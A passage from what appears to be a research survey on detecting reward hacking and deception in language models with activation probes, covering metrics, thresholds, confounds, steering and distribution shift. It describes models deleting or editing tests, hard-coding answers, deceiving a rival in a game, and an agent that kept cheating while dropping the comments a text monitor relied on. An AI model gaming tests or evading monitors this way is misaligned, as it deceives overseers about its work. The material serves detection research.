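| B | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |

Pooling all 20 attempts gives 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of a hack and an honest attempt. The detector correctly ranks the 81 pairs that match a hack on problem A with an honest attempt on problem B. It ranks one pair wrongly, and the other 18 are ties, which each count as half, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within each problem, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the detector doesn't separate hacks from honest attempts.

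The within-problem AUROC is the average

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \text{AUROC}_p$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of problems that have both hacks and honest attempts. On HackTrace, the difference was large for Qwen3-8B used as a judge of the finished files, which scored 0.922 when pooled and 0.785 within problems. It was small for the top-8 activation detector, at 0.992 and 0.987.

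Pooling datasets can have the same effect. The best text-based detector that Quan and colleagues tested, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had a pooled AUROC of 0.962 but averaged 0.943 over six separate datasets. GPT-5 Nano's pooled AUROC was lower than its average (0.817 versus 0.857), which can happen when a detector ranks examples fairly well within each dataset but gives some datasets higher scores overall.

The within-problem figure can't show such shifts, which matter to a team that uses one threshold for everything. It also leaves out problems that nobody hacked, even though honest attempts at them can cause false alarms. Such problems were among the 76 of HackTrace's 315 test problems that Jiang and colleagues had to exclude. An evaluation should therefore also report recall and false positives over all problems at a single threshold.

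### Set the threshold on separate honest data

A score of 0.5 has no special meaning as a threshold. Quan and colleagues asked language models for the probability that a response was a hack and flagged every response rated 50% or higher. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of honest responses, while GPT-5 Nano, which generally gave higher scores, wrongly flagged 35.3%.

A better method is to collect honest examples that the detector wasn't trained on, score them and choose the threshold that only the permitted share exceeds. The number of examples limits how strict a false positive rate the team can guarantee. Suppose the team puts the threshold at the highest of *m* honest scores. If the true false positive rate at that threshold were above *α*, the chance of seeing no higher score among *m* independent examples would be less than $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep this chance below 5%, the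 team needs

$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

A 5% false positive rate requires 59 honest examples, a 1% rate requires 299 and a 0.1% rate requires 2,995. The examples have to be independent, so thousands of attempts at a few dozen problems provide much less evidence than their number suggests. One of the four tests in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had only 23 independent honest units, so its detectors were not allowed to flag anything.

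The honest data should also come from the setting where the team will use the detector. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) set thresholds for jailbreak detectors on a curated set of harmless prompts. The detectors scored these prompts lower than real users' prompts, so the thresholds were too low and false positives rose on real traffic. One of the probes Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 7.76% of very long ones at the same threshold.

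A threshold can flag too many honest cases even when the new tasks come from the same benchmark as those used to set it. In the test with planted instructions, thresholds meant to flag 10% of honest cases flagged 18.7% to 20.0%. For the main activation probe, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time if the new honest cases were like those used to set the threshold.

A threshold can also have the right false positive rate on average but the wrong rate for each version of a task. Jiang and colleagues set the top-8 detector's threshold to flag 1% of honest trajectories in the main test set, then applied it to trajectories collected with neutral prompts. It flagged 0.1% of honest trajectories with read-only tests and 3.0% with editable tests. Honest scores within each version hardly changed with the prompt, so most of this difference probably already existed in the main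 test set, where a very low rate and a much higher one averaged 1%. A separate threshold for each version would fix this.

Real traffic used as honest data may contain hacks. If 1% of it is hacking and the detector scores every hack above all honest work, the top 1% of scores are all hacks. A threshold that flags 1% of this traffic would then flag no honest work, and would be higher than the team intended. Someone should therefore read the highest-scoring examples and remove any hacks before setting the threshold.

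If a team can say how bad each kind of error is, it can choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors. Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. A team watching for rare but serious cheating might give misses much more weight.

### Resample problems for confidence intervals

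Attempts at the same problem tend to resemble each other, so treating them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. For example, HackTrace's editable test data contain 333 successful hacks, but 80% of them come from three problems.

Jiang and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole problems. They draw the same number of problems at random, with replacement, and recalculate the AUROC. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. For the attention-pooled detector, the interval is 0.961–0.984 on the 155 editable-test problems that have both hacks and honest attempts. When they count only attempts that passed the visible tests, 17 such problems remain, and the interval widens to 0.729–0.968.

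When comparing two detectors, it's best to calculate the difference between them in each resample, because both tend to do worse on the same hard problems. The intervals for the top-8 detector (0.981 to 0.991) and one honesty probe (0.985 to 0.994) overlap, but the interval for their difference runs from 0.001 to 0.006 in the probe's favour, so the gap probably isn't due to chance in which problems were selected. These intervals don't account for labelling errors, whose effect could be just as large.

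### Check calibration before treating scores as probabilities

A detector is calibrated if about 80% of the generations it scores around 0.8 are hacks, and likewise for other scores. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group examples by score, take the gap between each group's average score and its actual share of hacks, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

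A monitor can rank examples well and still be poorly calibrated. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tests monitors of language models' sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems. The monitor with the highest AUROC also had the highest calibration error, 0.171, compared with 0.091 for a simpler monitor based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

Many probes are badly calibrated for rare hacks because of how developers train them. Giving both classes equal total weight, as Jiang and colleagues did, produces probabilities that are right only if half of all generations are hacks. For another base rate *b*, the odds need a correction:

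$$\frac{p_{\text{true}}}{1-p_{\text{true}}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b}{1-b}$$

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of generations are hacks, the corrected odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. The correction doesn't change the ranking, so a team that uses the scores only to decide what to flag can skip it.

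## Checking that the detector reads the behaviour and not something that goes with it

A detector can have a high AUROC, a well-chosen threshold and calibrated scores without detecting reward hacking. If hacks are usually shorter than honest answers in both the training and test data, a detector that only measures length will score well. Length is then a confound, meaning a property that goes with the label but isn't the behaviour. To test for a confound, a developer changes the data so that the property no longer goes with the label, then checks whether the detector still works.

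| What the detector may pick up | How it comes to match the label | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The style of a dataset | Hacks and honest examples come from different collections | Leave a whole dataset out of training and test on it |
| A permissive system prompt | Only the hacking examples had permission to cheat | Use matched prompts for both classes, and test on hacks under a neutral prompt |
| Answer length | Hacks are shorter or longer than honest work | Use length alone as a score, and compare answers of similar length |
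| A telltale function name or comment | The code calls its table of answers "hardcoded" | Vary the names, delete the comments and score the code again |
| The adapter | A model trained to hack wrote all the hacking examples | Run the same text through a different model |
| Chance patterns | There are more weights than examples | Shuffle the labels, retrain and see what score luck produces |

### Length, test results and comments

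Jiang and colleagues calculated how well some very simple scores separate hacks from honest work on HackTrace. When the agent could edit the tests, the length of its final turn had an AUROC of 0.216, or 0.784 if shorter turns are counted as more suspicious. Hacks probably had shorter final turns because in many of them the agent emptied the test file and wrote no solution. The top-8 activation detector scored 0.981, so it must use more than length, but its score should be compared with 0.784 rather than the 0.5 expected by chance.

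With read-only tests, the bigger worry is that the detector may be picking up whether the code passed the visible tests. Most shortcuts pass and most honest attempts fail, so the test result alone separates them with an AUROC of 0.742. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on passing trajectories only, where the test result can't distinguish the two. The activation detectors still scored 0.993 to 0.998.

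Some earlier versions had partly learned this confound. The first round of labels counted failed read-only hacks as honest, which tied the hacking label more closely to passing. When Jiang and colleagues scored probes trained on those labels against the corrected ones, the scores of probes with mean or last-token pooling fell from 0.995 to 0.977. Detectors that learn which tokens to focus on scored at least 0.995 against the same corrected labels.

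A feature can also reveal how the researchers produced the labels. One version of a text-based detector included a feature that was set only for trajectories the judge had assessed. This version had an AUROC of 0.883 on read-only data, where the agent couldn't edit the test file, even though its other features describe such edits. Removing the feature lowered the AUROC to 0.5. Jiang and colleagues left it out of their main comparison.

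Telltale words are a serious concern in HackTrace, because 93% of the hacks in the read-only test data name the shortcut in a comment. Jiang and colleagues translated activations into scores for words in the model's vocabulary. Words such as "hardcoded" and "expected" scored higher in hacks, and a classifier that used only 19 vocabulary items had an AUROC of 0.988, compared with 0.978 for the attention detector on the same data. Much of what an activation detector picks up could therefore be the model's representation of its own comments.

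Jiang and colleagues later tested this by accident when they trained the agent with a penalty from a text-based detector. The agent kept cheating but mostly stopped writing such comments. The text-based detector scored 339 of 344 shortcuts below 0.5. An activation detector not used in the training flagged 96% of them, so it didn't depend on the comments. Deleting comments and renaming variables in existing transcripts would be a version of the same test that takes less compute.

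### The adapter

Every hacking example in Wilhelm and colleagues' training data took both its text and its activations from the hack adapter, so their detector could have learned to recognise either.

Running each text through both versions of the model would show whether the detector responds to the adapter, the text or the combination of the two. Suppose the detector gives hacking text 0.9 with the hack adapter active and honest text 0.1 with the control adapter active. If honest text also scores 0.9 with the hack adapter active, the detector responds to the adapter. If hacking text still scores 0.9 with the control adapter active, the detector responds to something in the text. The detector depends on the combination of a hack and the model that wrote it only if both of these mismatched pairings score below 0.9.

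*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses a related design to follow a model through reinforcement learning. The probe uses the activation at the last token of the prompt. The model reads the same tasks and solutions at every checkpoint, so any change in the probe's scores must come from the model. If each checkpoint wrote its own solutions, the probe might only detect whichever exploit the model had learned by then.

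A developer can also run the transcripts through a model that did not write them. Zhang and colleagues' deception probe read the activations of such a model, so its AUROC of 0.979 must come from information in the transcripts. If a reward hacking probe does equally well on another model's activations, its accuracy is not evidence that the original model's activations contain anything missing from the transcripts.

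### What shuffled labels can show

To run a shuffled-label test, a developer randomly reassigns the hacking and honest labels, retrains the detector and records its score, then repeats this many times. Each repeat has to include the whole procedure, including any search over layers or features, because searching makes a high score by chance more likely. Shuffling within each programming problem keeps the number of hacks per problem the same. If the real score is no better than the top few per cent of the shuffled scores, it could be due to chance.

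This test does not rule out the other confounds in the table. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to length as well as to hacking, so a detector that only measures length will easily beat its shuffled versions.

### Holding out a whole dataset

Dataset style is hard to control for directly, since a detector can use differences between datasets that nobody has noticed. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how dataset style affects detectors that flag malicious prompts, such as jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails. Its benchmark combines about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, two of which Fomin merged for testing. Six of the resulting 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A detector that only recognised the dataset and guessed its more common label would be right about 90% of the time.

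Ordinary cross-validation puts examples from every dataset in both the training and test data, so a detector can score well by reading something that goes with the behaviour in those datasets. Fomin compared this method, using logistic probes on raw activations, with training on all the datasets except one and testing on the one left out, repeated for each dataset.

| Model | AUROC in ordinary cross-validation | AUROC with the dataset held out |
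|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

An official test split doesn't solve the problem if it comes from the same source as the training data. On six datasets with official test splits, the Llama probe's accuracy was 1 to 25 percentage points higher on the official split than when the whole dataset was held out of training. The failures also differ by model. In one held-out dataset of tool-using agents, probes on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks, while probes on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

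SAE features had a held-out AUROC of 0.838 on Llama, worse than raw activations. On Gemma they did better than raw activations, with an accuracy of 76.2% against 68.3%. On Llama, a classifier trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from was 96.6% accurate with SAE features and 89.1% accurate with raw activations, so both representations carry information about the prompt's source.

To find the features responsible, Fomin measured how much of its weight each SAE feature keeps when a dataset is left out:

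$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature *j* after training on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset *i*. A value near 1 means the feature is useful whichever dataset is left out. One feature that was much more active on malicious prompts kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out a single dataset, so comparing its activity on the two classes would not have revealed how much it depended on that dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% on Llama and 44% on Gemma kept less than half their weight. The Llama figure depends heavily on the cutoff, and ranges from 14% to 56% under stricter and looser ones.

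Finding these features didn't fix the detector. Removing the 14 that Fomin identified on Llama changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features compensated for them. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, changed held-out accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Deleting the 16 directions that best predicted the dataset gave the worst result. It raised accuracy on one dataset by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34, which suggests that these directions carry information about both the dataset and the attack.

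Factors other than shortcuts can contribute to the drop in AUROC, and Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause all of it. Leaving out a dataset can remove the only examples of a certain kind of attack. The held-out AUROC also pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, which can lower it if their scores aren't on the same scale. However, a team deploying a detector would face both new styles and new attacks, so the held-out figure is still more realistic.

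A training set for detecting reward hacking is riskiest when its hacks come from one collection and its honest examples from another, because any difference in style between the two collections then predicts the label. The paired answers in School of Reward Hacks mostly avoid this problem.

### When two labels always agree

Sometimes a confound matches the label in every training example, and no choice of classifier can separate the two. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with probes meant to detect the truth. In a game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user claiming to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

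| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The model answers with one of two letters. The prompt changes which letter stands for which bit from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a letter.

A researcher who has only examples of honest behaviour would train the probe on ally trials. The true bit and the prescribed answer are identical in those trials, so training a probe to predict either one gives the same weights. The researcher therefore can't tell from the training data which of the two the probe tracks.

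Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it deceived the rival every time. The final-layer activations on rival trials still contained the true bit, since probes trained on both ally and rival trials detected it with an AUROC of 1.000. Probes trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on the same activations, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth.

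The ally-trained probe is an almost perfect detector of the prescribed answer. Let $s_1$ be its score on a random rival trial where the true bit is 1, and $s_0$ its score on one where the true bit is 0. Its AUROC for the truth is

$$A_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

On rival trials the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so the positives and negatives swap places:

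$$A_{\text{prescribed}} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

When two scores are compared, the first is higher, the second is higher, or they are equal, so the probabilities of these three outcomes add up to 1. The AUROC for the truth and the AUROC for the prescribed answer also add up to 1, so a probe that has an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth must have an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

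Because the labels are identical, a probe could follow either of the two. Two other models in the study learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit. Probes trained on these models' ally trials reached 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials when scored against the truth.

The same problem can affect a reward hacking detector. Suppose all the hacks come from problems with contradictory tests and all the honest examples come from problems with correct tests. A detector that only recognises contradictory tests would then appear to detect hacks perfectly. Adding honest attempts at problems with contradictory tests, or hacks on problems with correct tests, would separate hacking from contradictory tests in the data.

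### Refitting a probe for each condition

Researchers often train a new probe for each prompt or checkpoint and compare the scores, but this can mislead. Jayabahu shows this by testing instructed Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights unchanged, on 14 versions of a system prompt about deceiving rivals. Probes trained on ally trials and refitted for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, trained under another version and then frozen, scored 0.875 to 1.000.

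For one version, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same trials, although both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials. The low score therefore came from refitting the probe and doesn't show that the prompt had removed the truth from the activations. Ordinary validation couldn't have revealed this problem, because it used only trials where the two labels agree.

Scores from frozen probes can also mislead. When Jayabahu tested frozen probes on a version of the game where the model has to work out the bit, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Reporting both scores is safer than relying on one.

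In these experiments, the model's answer is a single token and the main version of the game states the bit in the prompt, so the successful probes may only be reading a retained copy of it. In the version without a stated bit, a probe trained on both kinds of trial was at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But that model had been instructed to deceive and didn't do so reliably, and three attempts to train the behaviour with reinforcement learning failed.

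The probes trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples (700 rather than 350), and Jayabahu didn't compare probes trained on equal numbers. Training on both kinds also requires labelled examples of deception, which a team may not have for a model it hasn't yet caught deceiving.

### Adding or subtracting the direction

Steering is another way to check a direction. A researcher changes the activations along it while the model is working and sees whether the behaviour changes. If *v* is a direction of length one and $h_t$ the activation at token *t*, the two main methods are

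$$\text{addition: } h_t \leftarrow h_t + s\,v, \qquad \text{capping: } h_t \leftarrow h_t - \max(0,\; v^\top h_t - \tau)\,v$$

Addition shifts every token by the same amount *s*, which is negative when steering away from hacking. Capping changes only tokens whose projection exceeds a limit τ, and lowers the projection to τ.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* tests this on reward hacking itself. Qwen3.5-27B worked on coding problems from ImpossibleBench in runs of up to 120 turns. A judge model labelled each sentence-length segment of the transcripts as hacking or not, and separately labelled segments where Qwen explicitly declined to hack. The hacking labels had an F1 of 0.784 against human labels.

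The researchers built the direction from 24 runs. Within each run, they subtracted the average activation of the other segments from that of the hacking segments, then averaged the differences over runs. They did the same for declining segments, scaled both results to length one and subtracted the declining result from the hacking result. Five of the 24 runs had no hacking segments, so the hacking average came from only 19 runs.

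Comparing segments within a run cancels the effects of the problem and the prompt. The model faced contradictory tests both when it hacked and when it declined, so the direction is also unlikely to be detecting only that the tests were wrong.

To predict whether the next tool call would implement a hack, using the highest projection onto the direction over the last reasoning tokens (maximum pooling) worked better than using the average. Both predictors also included the turn number, the length of earlier reasoning and the number of earlier submissions, so these couldn't explain the difference. The paper shows its AUROCs only in charts, and monitoring wasn't its main purpose.

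The steering results are clearer. The researchers ran 30 test problems twice, both with contradictory tests and in their original form.

| Intervention | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved the original problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Capping at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Capping at −12 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Adding −2 times the direction | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Adding −6 times the direction | 0% | 78% | 77% |
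| Written rules against hacking in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |

With 60 runs per condition, the 90% confidence intervals for the hack rate are 18% to 37% without steering and 1% to 10% with steering, where the measured rate was 3%. The drop is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but a small loss of coding ability could go undetected. Written rules worked as well as steering, but most of their benefit disappeared when one sentence in the user's message told the model to disregard them.

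The direction also had some effect outside coding. On 309 writing tasks from School of Reward Hacks, subtracting it lowered the hack rate from 42% to 28%. In short stories where a character faces an awkward question, the character lied in 33% of stories without steering, 56% with strong steering towards hacking and 27% with equally strong steering away from it. The direction may therefore represent something broader than hacking, such as trickery.

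The hacking direction is also confounded with how close the model is to finishing, because the declining segments often came just before the model gave up and submitted its work. Subtracting the direction therefore pushes the model partly towards finishing. The researchers built a separate direction for being close to the next action, and its cosine similarity with the hacking direction was −0.24. Some of the drop in hacking may come from the model submitting sooner, before it has tried a hack. Steering with only the part of the hacking direction that is perpendicular to the next-action direction would test this explanation.

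The steering results also lack a comparison with random directions, which can change a model's behaviour too. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026), steering was tested on scenarios where Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had made something up. One deception direction turned 97% of the answers honest and another turned 86% honest, but random directions of the same size did so for 35% on average. In the reward hacking study, the solve rate stayed steady, which is some evidence that steering didn't simply disrupt the model.

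### Why a direction can detect without controlling

Suppose direction A represents the fact that a test file has changed, and direction B is one of many that influence whether the model changes it. Hacks differ from honest work by 4 standard deviations along A and 0.2 along B. If the values are normally distributed, A has an AUROC of 0.998 and B only 0.56. Subtracting A won't prevent the edit, because A only reflects an edit that has already happened, but subtracting enough of B could, even though B is nearly useless as a detector.

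*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a similar difference between detecting made-up answers and controlling them. One direction distinguished fake names from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000, but steering along it made fabrication worse. Another direction, for refusing to answer, did change the behaviour but was a weak detector. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.12 to 0.20 across four models.

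Results also depend on token position. In Luikham's study, probes for uninstructed deception had an AUROC of 0.981 on the answer tokens and 0.604 on the last token of the prompt, yet directions taken from that last prompt token worked best for steering. A plausible reason is that this token comes before the answer and can still influence it, while the answer tokens largely reflect what the model has already written.

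Whitening can also make a direction better for detection but worse for steering. In the earlier example, the difference in means was (2, 1) and the whitened direction was (0.5, 4). Adding (2, 1) to a typical honest activation moves it to where hacks usually lie, but adding (0.5, 4) moves it to where neither class is common, so the model may not respond as it would to a real hack. In all six of Sadeghi and Becker's main comparisons, the best probe was partly whitened and the best steering direction was closer to the plain difference in means.

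A failed steering test doesn't disqualify a detector. In Jayabahu's game, steering the reward-trained Gemma model along the direction that perfectly recovered the true bit made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used probes to predict how a model's written reasoning relates to its answer. Over 11,556 generations, steering along single probe directions did no better than steering along random directions.

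Directions found by weak probes are especially unlikely to control behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for directions that predict when a model will give in and change its answer. One that scored 0.632 clearly beat its shuffled-label baseline, but removing it from the activations had no effect. Removing one that scored 0.710 also had no effect, while removing one that scored 0.778 lowered the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, but the results show that a direction can carry information about a behaviour without the model using it to produce that behaviour.

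## Testing on new kinds of hack, new settings and a model still in training

A detector that passes every check on familiar data can still fail on a kind of hack it wasn't trained to recognise, on tasks that look different, or on a model whose weights have changed since the developer collected the detector's training data. Each of these is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a detector learned from and the data it is used on. There is little direct evidence on how these shifts affect the detection of reward hacking, and most of it comes from HackTrace, so this section also draws on results on deception.

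### New kinds of hack

Jiang and colleagues retrained their top-8 activation detector several times, each time leaving one kind of shortcut out of the hacking examples and testing it on that kind. They also trained it on only one version of the task, with either editable or read-only tests. The scores are AUROCs within the same programming problem.

| Kind of hack tested | Trained on every kind | Trained without this kind | Trained only on the other version of the task |
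|---|---|---|---|
| Test tampering | 0.968 | 0.764 | 0.818 |
| Hard-coding | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| Special-casing | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.981 |

The 0.992 for hard-coding is weaker evidence that the detector generalizes to new kinds of hack than it looks, because the training data still included special-casing. Both hacks write answers to the visible tests into the solution, and the human annotator and the judge often disagreed about which of the two a trajectory contained. The detector also did well in the last column, which is a harder test because the editable version has only 176 examples of hard-coding and special-casing combined, compared with 13,216 of test tampering.

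Test tampering doesn't resemble any of the hacks found in solution code, and a detector trained without examples of it ranked about one pair in four wrongly. A probe trained on hard-coded answers therefore can't be relied on to detect a deleted test.

How well a detector transfers also depends on the pooling method. After training on editable tests alone, the top-8 detector scored 0.959 on read-only tests, while attention pooling scored 0.671 and last-token pooling 0.592. Adding read-only examples to the training data raised the score for every pooling method to at least 0.995 and lowered scores on editable tests by at most 0.016. If a team already knows about a kind of hack, adding examples of it to the training data is much safer than relying on transfer.

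The agent in HackTrace could only submit a solution file and a test file, so the dataset has no examples of patching the test runner, exploiting a time limit or misleading a language model used as a grader. The coding direction in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* also reduced hacking in writing tasks, but that doesn't show it could flag a keyword-stuffed essay.

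### A different coding benchmark

Jiang and colleagues also applied their detectors, unchanged, to tasks based on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. The model gets one turn, there is no test file to edit and the prompt doesn't encourage cheating. They used 1,894 hacks written by versions of Qwen3.5-4B that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning, and 2,206 honest answers written by the original model and versions trained with a penalty for hacking. Qwen3-8B then read all the text, and the detectors used its activations rather than those of the models that wrote the answers.

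| Pooling | HackTrace test problems | Trained on editable tests, tested on read-only | MBPP tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.917 |
| Top 8 | 0.987 | 0.959 | 0.634 |

In cross-validation on HackTrace's training problems, top-8 pooling scored higher than attention, at 0.986 against 0.975. It was still the right choice when the tests changed from editable to read-only, but it was a very bad one on MBPP. A validation set drawn from the training tasks therefore can't show which readout will work best in other settings.

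The top-8 detector's scores also shrank towards zero, averaging 0.018 for hacks and 0.001 for honest answers. With an average of 0.018, at most 3.6% of the hacks could have scored 0.5 or more, so a threshold of 0.5 would have missed nearly all of them.

The 0.917 for attention may be too high. The hacks and the honest answers came from different versions of the model, so part of the score could reflect which version wrote the text. Every honest answer also passed all the hidden tests, so the detector was never tested on telling a hack from an honest failure.

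A detector may need a new threshold in a new setting even if it still ranks examples well. On HackTrace's read-only problems with a neutral prompt, the top-8 detector had a pooled AUROC of 0.995, but with the threshold carried over from the main test set it caught only 27 of the 37 shortcuts (73%). With so few examples, the true recall could be anywhere from about 57% to 85%.

### Agents that choose actions

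An agent may be inclined to hack even when it has no opportunity to. To study this, Wilhelm and Kao took the detector that Wilhelm and colleagues had built for single answers and ran it on agents. They used two settings, a text-based game about household tasks called ALFWorld and a simulated online shop called WebShop. They added exploits to ALFWorld, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished.

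The detector scored the agent's reasoning at each step. A logistic regression then used those scores to predict whether the next action would be risky. Wilhelm and Kao compared this with predictions that also used the model's uncertainty about its next token (entropy) and the context of the decision, such as the step number, the previous action and whether an exploit was available. These are the AUROCs for Qwen in ALFWorld:

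| Information used | Any bad action | Explicit exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Activation scores only | 0.565 | 0.769 |
| Activation scores and entropy | not reported | 0.744 |
| Activation scores, entropy and context | 0.667 | 0.756 |

The paper's conclusion that activation scores need context to be useful holds for bad actions in general, where the scores alone did little better than guessing. But the label for bad actions covers 53% of all steps and includes invalid and counterproductive moves, most of which aren't reward hacking. For explicit exploits, activation scores alone had the highest AUROC, and adding entropy improved only a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

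There were only 184 exploits in 7,322 steps. Flagging the 20% of steps that the activation-only predictor ranked highest would catch 68% of the exploits, but only about 9% of the flagged steps would contain one.

Another problem is that the AUROC of 0.769 could come from telling the adapters apart rather than from detecting individual exploits. The rates that Wilhelm and Kao report for each adapter imply that about 137 of the 184 exploits came from the one trained on 50% hacking data. (The 45.0% exploit rate given earlier for that adapter seems to count each exploit under two headings, because the 184 labelled steps match a rate of 22.5%.) A detector that only identified whether a step came from this adapter would have an AUROC of about 0.84. Within that adapter, activation features reached 0.834 at one reasoning length, but this was the best of several combinations and is based on 39 exploits.

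The WebShop results add little evidence. Predictions of bad purchases had AUROCs of 0.596 for Qwen, based on 30 cases, and 0.649 for Llama, based on 12. The researchers didn't test activation scores separately on WebShop, and a bad purchase isn't necessarily a hack.

### Whether one direction covers many forms of deception

Deception, like reward hacking, covers many different acts, and researchers have tested probes on more kinds of deception than of reward hacking. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on pairs in which the same factual statement follows an instruction to be honest or to be deceptive. They tested the probes on ten datasets of answers by Gemma-2-9B, including role-play, deliberate underperformance and lying under pressure.

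| Probe | Average AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard instruction pair | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the classes in nearly every dataset, though some of that information may have been confounds specific to the dataset. No single direction the researchers tried worked well on all ten.

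The 0.797 is inflated because it comes from choosing the best probes after seeing their results. Natarajan and colleagues checked this by choosing the best probe on half of each dataset and testing it on the other half, where it ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. They also generated new test data for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and forgery. The probe designed for a type ranked among the top three for that type in 8 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance. Matching a probe to the expected behaviour therefore helps, but not reliably.

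However, probes for six of the sixteen types, including evasion, exaggeration and forgery, gave similar scores to the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.85. A few overlapping directions seem to describe the types better than a single direction or one per type.

The wording of the instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC across 2,000 probes, while the choice of layer accounted for 2.7%. For reward hacking, the equivalent decision is which hacks to contrast with which honest work, and it is probably worth spending more effort on that than on a search over layers.

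Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a worse kind of failure. They trained probes on lies that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them in other situations. On Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a logistic probe at about two-thirds of the model's depth scored 0.84 when the model had been told to convince a user of something false about itself, but 0.13 when the model falsely denied having hazardous knowledge.

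Reversing the probe's sign would give 0.87 on the denials but 0.16 on the first task. A team would need labelled examples from the new setting to know which sign to use. A probe trained on the denials reached 0.95, although, unlike the first probe, it used activations taken after a follow-up question about deception.

Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents the two kinds of lie in opposite ways. The probe may instead track something like caution, which could accompany honesty in the training data and lying in the denials. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features didn't help. In a separate comparison on Gemma-2-27B, logistic probes averaged 0.50 on raw activations and 0.48 on SAE features over the four test sets.

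Training on all the types of lie together was never the best option in this study, whereas adding the missing kind of hack fixed the problem in HackTrace. The results probably differ because HackTrace's extra examples came from the same environment as the test, while the added lies all came from one dataset that was quite unlike the test situations. Variety seems to help when it covers the situations the detector will be used in. Both deception studies used small training sets, so they don't show how well a much larger one would work.

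### A probe on a model that is learning to hack

Reinforcement learning also produces a shift, because every update changes the model. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that tracked a probe during such training. In that experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a site for practising coding interviews. A flaw in the setup let the model's code replace the function that ran the tests. The prompt included the function's name but didn't mention the flaw.

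Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. It found the flaw after about 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps, and by the end it hacked in about 79% of its answers to new problems.

The probe was a logistic regression on layer 34 of 36. The researchers trained it on hacks written by models that had learned to hack, but recorded the activations from the original model. They also varied the function's name so that the probe couldn't rely on it. The probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out data. The researchers set its threshold for a 5% false positive rate.

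They then trained new models, using the probe either to lower the reward of flagged answers (a penalty) or to leave those answers out of the update (screening). None of the three penalty runs ended in reward hacking, even though the probe was only about 80% accurate during that training. One of the three screening runs ended in reward hacking.

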